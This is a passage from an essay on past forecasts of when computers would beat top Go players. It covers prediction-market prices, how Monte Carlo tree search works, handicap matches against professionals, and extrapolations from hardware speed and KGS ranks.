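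Some spectators of both matches also made forecasts about stronger players, which were less accurate than their forecasts of the matches. Before the 2010 match, the poster Mike Novack thought it "close to certain" that programs would not match a high-ranking professional any time soon, even after another breakthrough as large as Monte Carlo tree search. Magicwand, a strong amateur, said he could not lose to a computer in his lifetime, because a single bad move can lose a game of Go and programs would misread complicated positions. During the 2012 rematch he shortened this to twenty years. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, hyperpape replied that he had almost no doubt a computer would beat Magicwand within ten years, since Zen's machines had been gaining more than a stone a year for four years. Even after Zen won, another poster in the thread thought Go would remain beyond computers for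 "another 20 to 30 years, maximum".

These were hobbyists writing on a forum, so their dates carry less weight than those of programmers. But the people who expected professionals to keep beating programs for decades had just watched Zen win 3–1 against a man who had beaten The Many Faces of Go 4–0 thirteen months earlier. They still expected professionals to stay ahead because they believed the last few ranks would be much harder to gain. Magicwand, for example, wrote that each further stone was getting harder.

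### The Foresight Exchange

The clearest evidence of what people expected in 1997 about a computer Go champion comes from the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game based on the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for "idea futures". Players used play money to trade claims about the future, including one that a computer would become the Go champion before 2020. In August, the month after The New York Times published Hut's estimate, a program beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, in six straight games, and a member of an email list asked how long humans would stay ahead at Go. The programmer Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, replied that the claim was trading at about 60 percent.

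A price in such a market works as a probability because of how claims pay out. If a claim pays 100 units when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a player who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects it to pay 70 units on average, so buying at 60 looks profitable. A player who thinks the chance is 50 percent would rather sell at that price. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. The price then reflects the players' beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more.

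This price may not be a reliable forecast. Players had no real money at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. The claim also had more than twenty-two years to run. A player who was certain that a computer would win, bought at 60 and held the claim until the end of 2019 would have earned only about 2.3 percent a year, so even well-informed players might not have bothered to correct a wrong price.

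Finney took the price to mean that a computer was unlikely to become Go champion soon, because the players saw a 40 percent chance that none would do so before 2020, even with far more powerful hardware and better software. That is a fair reading, but the price was also much more optimistic about computer Go than the best-known individual forecasts. It implies that the players thought a computer champion more likely than not before 2020, whereas Hut expected it to take a century and Levy named 2035.

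The price implies a rough date for a computer champion. A constant 4 percent chance each year would give a cumulative chance that passes 50 percent in 2014 and reaches 60 percent by 2020. The players probably expected the yearly chance to rise as programs improved, which would move the 50 percent date closer to 2020. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, both between 2014 and 2020.

The Brier score measures how good a probability forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. AlphaGo never held a human title, so scoring the claim as true means accepting that beating the top-ranked player in a match made it the champion. On that reading, the market's score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. The table compares this with the scores for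 other probabilities:

| Probability of a computer champion before 2020 | Score if it happened | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% (Foresight Exchange) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Hut did not give a probability for 2020, but someone who expected computers to need a century to master Go might have put it at 5 percent or lower, for a score of at least 0.90. Someone who expected a computer champion in about 2035 might have said 20 percent. The market did much better than either, and somewhat better than a coin toss. But one event is too little to show that its players had special insight. If DeepMind had taken up Go five years later, the same price might well have scored 0.36, worse than the coin toss.

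## How Monte Carlo tree search works and what it won, 2006 to 2010

The French researcher Rémi Coulom found a better way for Go programs to search, and his program Crazy Stone used it to win the 9 by 9 Go tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad in Turin. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) described the method, now known as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). By 2008 every leading program used Monte Carlo methods, and programs had begun to win handicap games against professionals.

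### One pass through the search

At each turn, the program starts with a tree that contains only the present position. It then repeats four steps until its thinking time runs out:

1. It descends the tree, choosing a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays the game from there to the end, using fast and partly random moves for both sides, and counts the score. This is the playout.
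4. It goes back up the path it took, adding one visit to each position and recording who won.

Suppose Black is to move and has won 9 of the 12 playouts so far, including 6 of the 7 that began with a certain move. If the next playout begins with the same move and White wins, the records become 9 out of 13 and 6 out of 8. The program keeps these totals and discards the moves of the playout. It tries moves with good records more often, so the tree grows deep below them and stays shallow elsewhere.

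A finished playout is easy to score because the board is nearly full. Coulom's slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* list only one piece of Go knowledge, a rule against filling one's own eyes. Without that rule, random players would keep killing their own living groups.

MoGo, a program by Sylvain Gelly, Olivier Teytaud and other researchers in France, used more knowledge. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) explains how it chose moves in a playout. When the last move threatened to capture some stones, MoGo saved them if it could. Otherwise it played a move that fit a familiar pattern around the last move, or a random move if it found no such pattern.

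Better moves in the playouts did not always make the program stronger. Rimmel and colleagues stress that it matters more that the playouts favour neither Black nor White. If the playouts usually misplay the same fight in White's favour, running a million more will not correct the error.

### The UCT formula

The program needs a rule for choosing moves as it descends the tree. If it always took the move with the best record, a good move that lost its first playout might never get a second. If it tried every move equally often, it would waste most of its playouts on bad ones. A gambler has the same problem when looking for the best of several slot machines with unknown payout rates.

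Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took a formula designed for the slot machines and applied it at every position in the tree. They called the result UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. The program picks the move with the highest score:

score = W/n + C × √(ln N / n)

n is the number of times the program has tried the move from this position, and W is how many of those playouts the side to move won. N is the number of times it has tried any move from the position, and ln is the natural logarithm. C is a constant that the programmer sets, and in the slot-machine formula it is √2 (about 1.41).

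The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move and slowly grows while it tries others. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and tried two moves:

| Move | Wins | Visits | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 0.625 | 0.339 | 0.964 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 1.179 |

The program tries B next, although A has won more often, because 20 visits are too few to be sure that B is worse. If B keeps winning about half its playouts, the program will try it about 24 more times before going back to A. A smaller constant makes the program explore less. With C at 0.3, A would score 0.697 and B 0.644, so the program would try A next instead.

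Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of playouts grows, but the proof is little help if the number required is enormous. In tests on small artificial games, UCT needed about as many trials to find the best move every time as the pruned search that chess programs use. For both methods, the number of trials grew roughly with the square root of the size of the game tree, and in Go even that square root is too large to be practical. But UCT could be faster than the chess method if a small error rate was acceptable, as it is in Go, where a program only has to make fewer errors than its opponent.

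### RAVE and the choice of a move

A Go position has so many legal moves that the program can try most of them only a few times. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) describes a remedy called rapid action value estimation (RAVE). A good place for a stone often stays good whatever happens elsewhere on the board, so RAVE judges a move using every playout through the position in which the same side played there, whether immediately or later.

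In one of their examples, Black had played a certain move immediately in only one playout, which Black lost. But Black had played it at some point in nine playouts and won seven of them. The program combines the two records:

value = (1 − β) × W/n + β × W′/n′

W′ and n′ are the wins and playouts in the RAVE record. The weight β starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the program gathers direct results for the move. It has to fall because RAVE can mislead in a close fight, where a move may be vital now and useless two moves later. With β at 0.9, the move in the example is worth 0.1 × 0/1 + 0.9 × 7/9, or 0.70.

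Gelly and colleagues found that with RAVE, MoGo played best when C was 0, which removes the uncertainty bonus. RAVE already updates the estimates for moves the program has not chosen, so the program has less need to try them deliberately.

When time runs out, the program must choose a move. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version chose the move with the highest win rate, but Go programs commonly play the most visited move. Schaeffer and colleagues, who describe a similar rule based on the number of wins, compare a move that won 7 of 10 playouts with one that won 65,000 of 100,000. The first has the higher win rate, 70 percent against 65, but its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 0.15 for the second. If the first move really is better, its visit count will usually catch up with further playouts.

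### Why this mattered for forecasts

With MCTS, programs no longer needed an evaluation function, so forecasters no longer had a reason to wait for a good one. This also weakened David Levy's argument for slow progress, because a program could now estimate a position's value without explanation from strong players. Knowledge of Go still helped. Zen, one of the strongest programs by 2009, used a lot of it in its playouts, according to its author.

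Programs also now benefited from faster computers. A program with more computing power can run more playouts, which makes its win rates more accurate and its tree deeper. Coulom noted in his slides that Crazy Stone's strength grew with its thinking time. Forecasters now had a possible link between hardware and playing strength, as they already had in chess.

Some people changed their forecasts early. *I wasn't sure it would ever happen*, a February 2007 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discussed the news about UCT. One reader commented that MoGo had already reached about 3 kyu on KGS. He doubted supporters' claims that the method would keep improving with more computing power, but he was now less confident that a 1 dan program was more than ten years away. A program reached that rank about two years later.

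Extra processors helped less than extra time. As Gelly and colleagues explain, a single processor can use the result of each playout to choose the next one. Hundreds of processors running at once have to start many playouts before the others have finished, so some of their work is wasted.

### From nine stones to six

On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, MoGo played Kim Myungwan, an 8p, with nine stones, the largest handicap in normal use. It won by one and a half points. MoGo ran on 800 cores of Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer, according to Gelly and colleagues. (computer-go.info lists 800 machines with four cores each, which is probably a mistake.)

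Bob Hearn, a spectator, wrote that people had assumed the computer would be slaughtered (reproduced in Boylston Chess Club, *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress*, 2008). Even David Doshay, the Go programmer who had suggested the match, said he was shocked (American Go E-Journal, *Computer Beats Pro at U.S. Go Congress*, 2008).

Kim Myungwan told the E-Journal that once MoGo had the lead, it answered his attacks by playing safe, even when that meant giving up stones. "It's like a machine," he said. Monte Carlo tree search produces this style because it counts a playout as a win whether the margin is half a point or fifty. The program therefore chooses a nearly certain small win over a risky large one.

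Kim also played MoGo at faster speeds, winning when he gave it nine and eleven stones and losing when he gave it twelve. The extra time in the longer game therefore seems to have been worth two or three stones to MoGo, even though Kim also had more time to think. These are single games, but they fit Coulom's observation about thinking time.

The table gives some of the main handicap games against professionals on the full board, mostly from the list on computer-go.info:

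| Date | Program and hardware | Professional | Stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | MoGo, 256 cores for part of the game | Catalin Taranu, 5p | 9 | Taranu won |
| August 2008 | MoGo, 800 cores | Kim Myungwan, 8p | 9 | MoGo won |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Aoba Kaori, 4p | 8 | Crazy Stone won |
| September 2008 | MoGo, 800 cores | Kim Myungwan, 8p | 7 | Kim won 2–0 |
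| December 2008 | Crazy Stone, 8 cores | Aoba Kaori, 4p | 7 | Crazy Stone won |
| February 2009 | MoGo, 640 cores | Chou Chun-hsun, 9p | 7 | Chou won 3–1 |
| February 2009 | The Many Faces of Go, 32 cores | James Kerwin, 1p | 7 | The Many Faces of Go won |
| August 2009 | MoGo, 640 cores; The Many Faces of Go, 32; Zen, 8 | Chou Chun-hsun, 9p | 7 | Chou won all three games |
| November 2010 | Zen, a cluster of PCs | Aoba Kaori, 4p | 6 | Zen won |

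Progress against the best players was much slower than the record handicaps suggested. Programs won with nine stones in August 2008, eight in September and seven in December, a trend that would have led to an even game by about February 2010. But the opponent had changed from an 8p to a 4p, and these records leave out defeats. Between September 2008 and July 2010, Chou gave programs seven stones in ten games and won nine, so a fair handicap against him would have been larger than seven stones.

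The matches do not show clearly how much MoGo gained from its supercomputer. Olivier Teytaud posted its results from a visit to Taiwan in September 2008. On 16 cores, MoGo beat a 5 dan amateur five times with four handicap stones, which suggests a level of at least 1 dan. On 480 cores, it beat two 6 dan amateurs with five stones, which suggests the same minimum level. On 320 cores, it lost to another 6 dan with four stones. So few games against different people could easily hide a gain of a stone or two, but they show no dramatic improvement from thirty times as many cores.

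### Fuego's win on the small board

On the 9 by 9 board, programs were already playing professionals without a handicap. MoGo beat Guo Juan, a 5-dan professional, in a ten-minute game in 2007, and beat Taranu at a slower pace in 2008. On 22 August 2009, Fuego, a University of Alberta program running on 80 cores, became the first program to beat a top professional in an even game when it defeated Chou by two and a half points on Jeju Island, South Korea.

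Fuego played White and received a komi of 7.5 points. The human experts at the event thought this too generous on such a small board and suggested 6.5. Chou won the return game with White. *9x9 Go as Black with Komi 7.5*, a paper by the MoGo team, reports the only two games that programs had won as Black against professionals. Fuego's "even game" was therefore somewhat easier to win than the name suggests, but beating a player of Chou's strength was still remarkable.

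It revealed little about play on the full board. The same weekend, Chou gave three programs a seven-stone handicap on the full board and beat them all. His account of an earlier visit by MoGo, in September 2008, shows the same contrast. In one 9 by 9 game, he was shocked to find at move 11 that his position was lost, and he had to set a trap to win. In the full-size game, he knew by move 30 that he would win, despite giving seven stones.

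Part of the reason is that the full board allows many more moves. There are about 40 million ways to play the first four moves on the 9 by 9 board and about 17 billion on the full board, over 400 times as many. Games on the full board are also several times longer, so a program's tree covers a much smaller share of the possible continuations, and the program has to rely more on its playouts.

Strategy also differs between small and large boards. Rimmel and colleagues explain that MCTS programs tended to build a large framework of stones in the middle of the board and neglect the corners. Such a framework can win the game by itself on a small board, but on a large one the opponent has room to take the corners and then invade the middle. In August 2009 Chou took all four corners against The Many Faces of Go and then invaded its centre.

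On the 9 by 9 board, programs became competitive with professionals within a few years of replacing the evaluation function with playouts. This suggests that the main obstacle there had been the lack of a good evaluation function. On the full board, programs using playouts were still more than seven stones weaker than Chou, so the size of the board was also a serious obstacle.

### What the players expected next

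The professionals talked mostly about handicaps. After his defeat, Kim Myungwan said he had "no chance" if he gave MoGo nine stones, and added, "It would even be difficult with eight stones." According to a 2008 editorial by the ICGA, the association for computer games research, Coulom took this as a challenge and arranged Crazy Stone's eight-stone game against Aoba. But the following month Kim gave MoGo only seven stones and won twice. In one game MoGo spent moves 39 to 73 chasing stones it could not catch, a mistake most club players would avoid.

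After the games on Jeju, the human experts thought programs could win reliably with seven stones if they made fewer early mistakes in the corners. The experts also proposed the 13 by 13 board as the next challenge. Müller (2010) reports in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* that, a year later, Chou expected programs to win six or more games out of ten against him on the 9 by 9 board if they always had White. On the full board, he put the best of them at 1 dan amateur.

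Darren Cook gave a higher estimate after Crazy Stone's seven-stone win, suggesting that the program might be 4 or 5 dan by Japanese standards and perhaps 2 or 3 dan in Europe (American Go E-Journal, *Computer Defeats Pro At 7 Stones*, 2008). A forecaster who trusted Cook would have started up to four ranks closer to the top than one who trusted Chou. Cook was judging from one game against a 4-dan professional, while Chou had played many games against several programs.

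None of these remarks gave a year for an even game on the full board. Doshay came closest to a forecast when he told the E-Journal that programs had improved by nine stones in a year and added, "I suspect the next nine will fall quickly now." Two years later programs still needed six stones against Aoba, and it took seven years for one to beat a professional without a handicap. Hearn was more cautious, writing that "the days of human superiority may be numbered" if computers kept getting faster at their usual rate.

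## Forecasts made from computer speed, 2007 to 2009

In 2007 and 2008, two forecasters used the expected growth in computer speed to estimate when a program would beat the best Go players. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped design Deep Blue at IBM, thought a champion-level machine was possible by 2017. Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, calculated that a program would match a strong professional in about 2040.

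### Hsu's plan for a brute-force machine

By 2007, Hsu was working at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he was organising a student project to test his ideas about Go. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that engineers could build a machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same brute-force search as Deep Blue.

Hsu's confidence came from the history of computer chess. Until the late 1970s, most chess programmers wanted their programs to consider only the moves a thoughtful person would, and the results were mediocre. Then David Slate and Larry Atkins wrote a program that examined every legal move. They believed it played like an ordinary tournament player, but on a supercomputer it won a tournament two classes higher. Later measurements showed that searching one move deeper raised a program's rating by 200 to 300 points, enough to beat the shallower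 version in about four games out of five. Hsu thought that Go programmers, who dismissed brute force, were repeating the early chess programmers' mistake.

He first had to deal with the size of the tree. Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead, and standard pruning cut the number of positions to about its square root. For Go, Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning. The program imagines that the player to move passes, which gives the opponent two moves in a row, and then searches less deeply than usual. If the player still has a good position after such a sacrifice, the program assumes that the opponent would have avoided this line and stops examining it. Hsu estimated that using this trick throughout the search would reduce the count to about its fourth root. With his figures of 38 possible moves per turn in chess and 200 in Go, the numbers for a 12-move search are roughly:

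| Pruning | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Standard | 3 billion | 64 trillion |
| Standard and null-move | 55,000 | 8 million |

If the estimate was right, a Go program with both kinds of pruning would have fewer positions to examine than Deep Blue had in chess.

The machine would still have to evaluate the positions it reached. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones lives can take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A game often has more than ten such groups at once, and because they affect each other, the numbers of positions to search can multiply instead of adding up. He proposed storing each result and reusing it until something changed in that part of the board. In chess this saves no time overall, because the bookkeeping takes as long as the searches it replaces. Hsu expected it to work better in Go, where most fights occupy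 a small area. Evaluating a whole position might then take no more searching than solving one life-and-death problem, or at most a million positions.

Hsu therefore needed a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He thought a single new chip could be a hundred times as fast as all of Deep Blue, and that linking 480 of them would increase the speed at least another hundredfold. He expected ten years of progress in chip manufacturing to provide the last factor of a hundred. Deep Blue had examined 200 million positions a second, and the new machine would examine more than 100 trillion. Hsu's "gut feeling" was that one trillion would be enough.

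### Why Go programmers objected

Many Go programmers exchanged ideas on the computer-go email list, and several had already tried null-move pruning. In Joshua Shriver's thread *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007), Erik van der Werf wrote that it made the search tree much smaller in his program Magog, but the program consistently played worse. Magnus Persson's program Viking searched deeper with it but became no stronger. Rémi Coulom blamed the shallower search that follows the imaginary pass. A threat in Go can take many moves to carry out, so a shallow search and the evaluation function may both miss it.

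Another subscriber, Eric Boesch, pointed out that a leading chess programmer, Chrilly Donninger, had already written a chess-style Go program with an experienced Go programmer. Boesch estimated that it was about 600 rating points behind the best programs on the 9 by 9 board. A program rated 600 points below its opponent wins about 3 percent of its games.

The critics also thought Hsu had underestimated the evaluation problem. He had written that a program must calculate several moves ahead to be sure a stone is alive. A blog post, Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, replied that this problem is as difficult as the game itself. Boesch gave the example of a single black stone in the middle of an empty board. Anyone can see that it can live, but he bet that nobody would prove it in the next five years, even with a computer. He thought a hundred random playouts might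 give the right answer in positions that are easy to guess but hard to prove.

In a sidebar, Hsu had offered a hunch that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role in beating the best players on the full board. Chris Fant thought Hsu lost credibility by writing this, and Don Dailey, another programmer, called Monte Carlo the most probable future direction. But Steve Uurtamo, also on the list, sided with Hsu because the new programs were at most a stone or two better than the old ones on the full board.

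### How much credit Hsu deserves

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years after Hsu's article appeared and Ke Jie fourteen months later, both within the ten years Hsu had forecast. But AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, and the critics were right about Hsu's method. In July 2014 IEEE Spectrum itself introduced the article by Schaeffer and colleagues with a line suggesting that programs might use randomness "to finally master" Go.

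Hsu's forecast of 2017 depended on null-move pruning. Without it, a 12-move search in Go involves about 21,000 times as many positions as Deep Blue's search in chess. At the rate of progress Hsu assumed, a hundredfold every ten years, computers would need another 22 years to make up the difference. This correction moves his forecast to about 2039, even if storing life-and-death results worked as well as he hoped.

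Hsu was right about the broader principle that search on fast computers could replace much of the knowledge that programmers were writing by hand. A subscriber to the list who signed as GCP later argued that Go programmers had in effect adapted the brute-force methods of chess, since Monte Carlo programs also grew stronger with faster hardware. This is generous to Hsu, who had ruled out a major role for Monte Carlo. He deserves more credit for expecting that someone would pay for a full-scale project, which David Levy had not foreseen.

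Ten years is also a common guess. Hsu's article opens with Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who predicted in 1957 that computers would surpass humans at chess in ten years, but it took forty. Hsu gave detailed reasons for his forecast, but the most important ones were wrong, so its accuracy was largely luck.

### Hearn's thirty-two years

In August 2008, after watching MoGo's nine-stone win over Kim Myungwan, Hearn calculated how long the program would need to catch up with Kim if only its hardware improved. He sent the calculation to the computer-go list again in early 2009, shortly before giving a talk at the February meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He asked when a computer would first beat any professional in an even game, and when one would routinely beat the best. Hearn also reported James Kerwin's loss to The Many Faces of Go from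 that meeting. The 32 years run from August 2008, when he made the calculation, to 2040.

The calculation has three inputs:

- **Strength per doubling.** One of MoGo's programmers had said that with twice the computing, MoGo won 63 percent of its games against the ordinary version. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so one stone required two doublings.
- **Time per doubling.** He assumed that computers doubled in speed every two years.
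- **Stones to gain.** Kim had said that even eight stones would be difficult, so Hearn put the gap at eight.

Hearn multiplied eight stones by two doublings per stone and two years per doubling to get 32 years. He called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and asked the list to tell him where he was wrong. The answer surprised him because ten years had seemed "intuitively reasonable". He guessed that better algorithms might shorten the estimate by a decade.

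### How far the answer moves

Converting 63 percent into half a stone was the shakiest step. In the usual rating systems, equal gains in strength multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. A 63 percent chance is odds of 1.7 to 1, so two doublings give odds of 2.9 to 1, or a 74 percent chance. Hearn was in effect assuming that a player one stone stronger wins 74 percent of even games. If the stronger player instead wins two-thirds of them, as a rule of thumb has it, one stone takes only about 1.3 doublings, and the wait falls to 21 years.

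The same input could also be too optimistic, because MoGo had won those games against itself. Hearn warned that the gain might be smaller against other opponents, and Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's programmers, gave a reason to expect this in an interview in *2010 Super Computer Go* (Shotwell 2010). He said that programs like MoGo handled positions with several unfinished fights badly, and were very weak in races between two groups to capture each other. A person counts how many moves each side needs, while the program has to simulate the moves in many orders. Two copies of MoGo share this weakness, so neither is good at exploiting it in the other. If the gain against people were only half as large, Hearn's method would give 64 years.

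It was also unclear whether each further doubling would help as much as the last. Dailey and Uurtamo had argued about this in Shriver's thread. Uurtamo noted that the available tests covered only fairly weak programs, and that almost any curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Dailey replied that people had been predicting an end to the gains in chess for decades, without evidence, and that the gains had tapered off only very gradually. But Dailey, the list's strongest defender of scaling, also guessed that no program would beat the top human for "a few decades", which was similar to Hearn's forecast.

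How fast computers improve matters less. Hsu's hundredfold improvement per decade implies a doubling every eighteen months, which would reduce Hearn's figure from 32 years to 24.

The number of stones depends on which professional is the target. Hearn used eight, the distance to Kim, an 8p, but his first question to the list was about any professional. If MoGo was 2 or 3 dan, as Kim judged, and 1p equals 5 to 7 dan amateur, the gap was two to five stones, or 8 to 20 years by Hearn's method.

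The table shows what happens to the forecast for a program as strong as Kim when the other inputs change:

| Assumption | Calculation | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearn's inputs | 8 × 2 × 2 | 32 | 2040 |
| Computers double in speed every 18 months | 8 × 2 × 1.5 | 24 | 2032 |
| One stone takes 1.3 doublings | 8 × 1.3 × 2 | 21 | 2029 |
| Gains against people are half as large | 8 × 4 × 2 | 64 | 2072 |
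| Algorithms add as much strength as hardware | 8 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 | 16 | 2024 |
| All three favourable changes together | 8 × 1.3 × 1.5 ÷ 2 | 8 | 2016 |

The last row gives 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but a forecaster in 2008 had no strong reason to prefer it to the rows above. A range from 2016 to 2072 is also too wide to be of much use.

### The replies, and what happened

One subscriber thought the wait Hearn predicted would be closer to ten years. He pointed out that MoGo's team could borrow a bigger computer instead of waiting for faster chips. The team had nearly obtained 3,000 cores for the match with Kim, and the largest machines of 2008 had as many as 128,000 processors. That is 160 times the 800 that MoGo used, or a gain of 3.7 stones by Hearn's conversion. If computers then doubled in speed every eighteen months, the remaining 4.3 stones would take 13 years, and the subscriber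 expected better algorithms to shorten the wait further.

Hsu had relied on the same idea, since most of his millionfold gain came from building special chips in large numbers. But extra processors help Monte Carlo tree search less than faster ones do. By Hearn's conversion, the thirtyfold increase in cores during MoGo's Taiwan games should have made the program about two and a half stones stronger, but the results did not clearly show that gain.

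David Fotland expected better algorithms to shorten the wait. He told Shotwell that after switching to Monte Carlo tree search in early 2008, he had tried more than 400 variations in about half a year. He tested them in matches of 1,000 games, enough to detect a change of about three percentage points in the win rate. Later that year his program won both the 9 by 9 and the full-board tournaments at the Computer Olympiad. Another subscriber agreed with Fotland that programmers were "hardly scratching the surface", and predicted programs of professional strength within twenty years.

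Fotland was right. At the rate Hearn assumed, computers would have doubled in speed almost four times between August 2008 and March 2016, which by his conversion adds just under two stones. The other six stones had to come from better methods and larger machines. Hearn had allowed for better methods saving a decade, but by the same conversion a decade adds only two and a half stones.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware accounting for perhaps half of the gain. At that rate, the eight stones in Hearn's calculation would have taken eight years. Grace also found that each doubling of hardware added less strength than the one before, as Uurtamo had suspected. Holding algorithms fixed was therefore a much larger error than Hearn thought, but assuming a constant gain per doubling partly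 offset it.

Hearn's intuitive forecast was far more accurate than his calculation. Ten years from August 2008 is 2018, a year or two after AlphaGo's matches with Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, whereas the calculated date was more than twenty years too late. The calculation deliberately left out new methods, which had a very large effect. A January 2016 post in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* gives AlphaGo's record against Zen, Crazy Stone and another Monte Carlo program, Pachi, as 494 wins and one loss. If every doubling of speed produced a 63 percent win rate, a program would need nearly twelve doublings, or about 23 years at Hearn's rate, to gain an advantage that large.

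## Forecasts made from rising ranks, 2009 to 2012

Hearn had estimated how much strength faster computers would add. From 2009, forecasters could also measure how fast programs were improving overall. Zen, a program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, was playing people on KGS and rising through the dan ranks, and by March 2012 it was 6 dan in fast games. Forecasters who extended this trend predicted that a program would match the best players in four or five years, while people who guessed without a calculation tended to say ten years or more.

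### Zen's ranks on KGS

| Date | Rank | Time limits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 dan | – | – |
| August 2010 | 3 dan | Fast | – |
| June 2011 | 5 dan | Fast | Six PCs, 26 cores |
| January 2012 | 5 dan | Longer | – |
| March 2012 | 6 dan | Fast | Four PCs, 26 cores |

The rank for 2009 comes from *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. The others come from forum threads about each new rank, including *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010) and yoyoma's 2011 post in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*.

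In the fast games, each player had nine periods of 15 seconds and used one up whenever a move took longer. In the longer games, each player had 20 minutes and then five periods of 30 seconds. yoyoma wrote that programs were typically about one stone weaker at the slower pace. In June 2011, Hideki Kato, who ran Zen's hardware, estimated the same difference, with Zen at 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones. One poster in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* therefore refused to count the March 2012 rank as "really" 6 dan.

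Zen's last step, from 5 to 6 dan, probably came mostly from Ojima's changes to the program rather than from better hardware. Both groups of PCs had 26 cores, and the later group's combined clock speed was only about 20 percent higher. Newer chips also do more in each cycle, but by Hearn's conversion Zen would have needed four times the computing power to gain one stone.

These ranks were a better measure than the handicap matches because they were based on many more games. In autumn 2011 Zen earned a 4 dan rating by winning 60 of 83 games in 24 hours, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011). In March 2012 it won 62 percent of its first 58 rated games at 6 dan.

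The ranks could still be too high. One reader of yoyoma's thread asked why, if programs were 5 dan, none had beaten John Tromp the previous winter. yoyoma answered that Zen's hardware was too expensive for the terms of that bet, that the slower pace favoured Tromp, and above all that Tromp had played much more seriously than the typical opponent on KGS. If casual opponents inflated Zen's rank by the same amount every year, a forecaster could measure Zen's rate of progress correctly but would underestimate how far it had to go.

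### Four stones against Takemiya

On 17 March 2012, at a symposium in Japan, Zen played two handicap games against Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional. Zen won by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). Each side had 30 minutes, followed by 60 seconds a move. Zen was ranked 5 dan on KGS under similar time limits.

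The result fits that rank. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* places a 9p at 9 dan on the amateur scale and counts a four-stone handicap as a difference of three and a half ranks. On those assumptions, a player who needs exactly four stones against a 9p is about 5½ dan. Progress since 2010 also looked fast. In May of that year, Olivier Teytaud had told Shotwell that beating top professionals with a seven-stone handicap was still too hard for programs.

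Two games could understate or overstate Zen's strength. Monte Carlo programs tend to win by small margins, so a 20-point margin suggests that Zen could have won with fewer handicap stones. But Takemiya had won his world titles in the late 1980s, and the best players of 2012 were probably stronger than he was by then. The American Go E-Journal also cautioned that Zen had won partly by avoiding fights and relying on its excellent judgement of the whole board. With a smaller handicap it would have to play a riskier style, at which it might not improve as steadily.

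### Dividing the gap by the rate

The simplest way to turn these ranks into a forecast is to divide the remaining gap by the speed at which programs were closing it:

years = gap in stones ÷ ranks gained per year

Title matches are long games, so the calculation should start from Zen's 5 dan rank in longer games, not its 6 dan in fast ones. For the rate of improvement, a forecaster could use Zen's gain of four ranks in the three years from 2009 to 2012, or the more cautious figure of one stone a year, which Grace later found for the previous three decades.

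The gap depends on where the best players fall on the amateur scale. The estimates given earlier put them anywhere from 7½ to 10 dan, and computer-go.info's figure of 9 dan lies in between. Counting from March 2012, the forecasts are:

| Level of the best players | Gap | At one rank a year | At four ranks in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7½ dan | 2½ stones | September 2014 | Early 2014 |
| 9 dan | 4 stones | March 2016 | March 2015 |
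| 10 dan | 5 stones | March 2017 | December 2015 |

All six dates are within about three and a half years of AlphaGo's matches with Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Kim Myungwan's game with MoGo suggested that an 8p was 11 or 12 dan, and a forecaster who trusted that result would have had to add another stone or two. Even then, progress of one rank a year gives a date of 2018 or 2019.

This agreement makes the method look more reliable than it was. The method assumed that programs would gain the last ranks as quickly as the earlier ones, but a slightly different rate gives a very different date. At half a rank a year, a gap of five stones would not close until 2022. There was also little evidence for the rate. Zen's record covered only three years. Grace reports David Fotland's warning that ratings from the decades before that were poor, because programs seldom entered tournaments for people and so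 had no proper ranks.

Zen soon fell behind the forecast, taking nearly four years to gain its next rank. The dates in the table were good because a different program, using a new method, made up for the delay.

### Yamashita's four years

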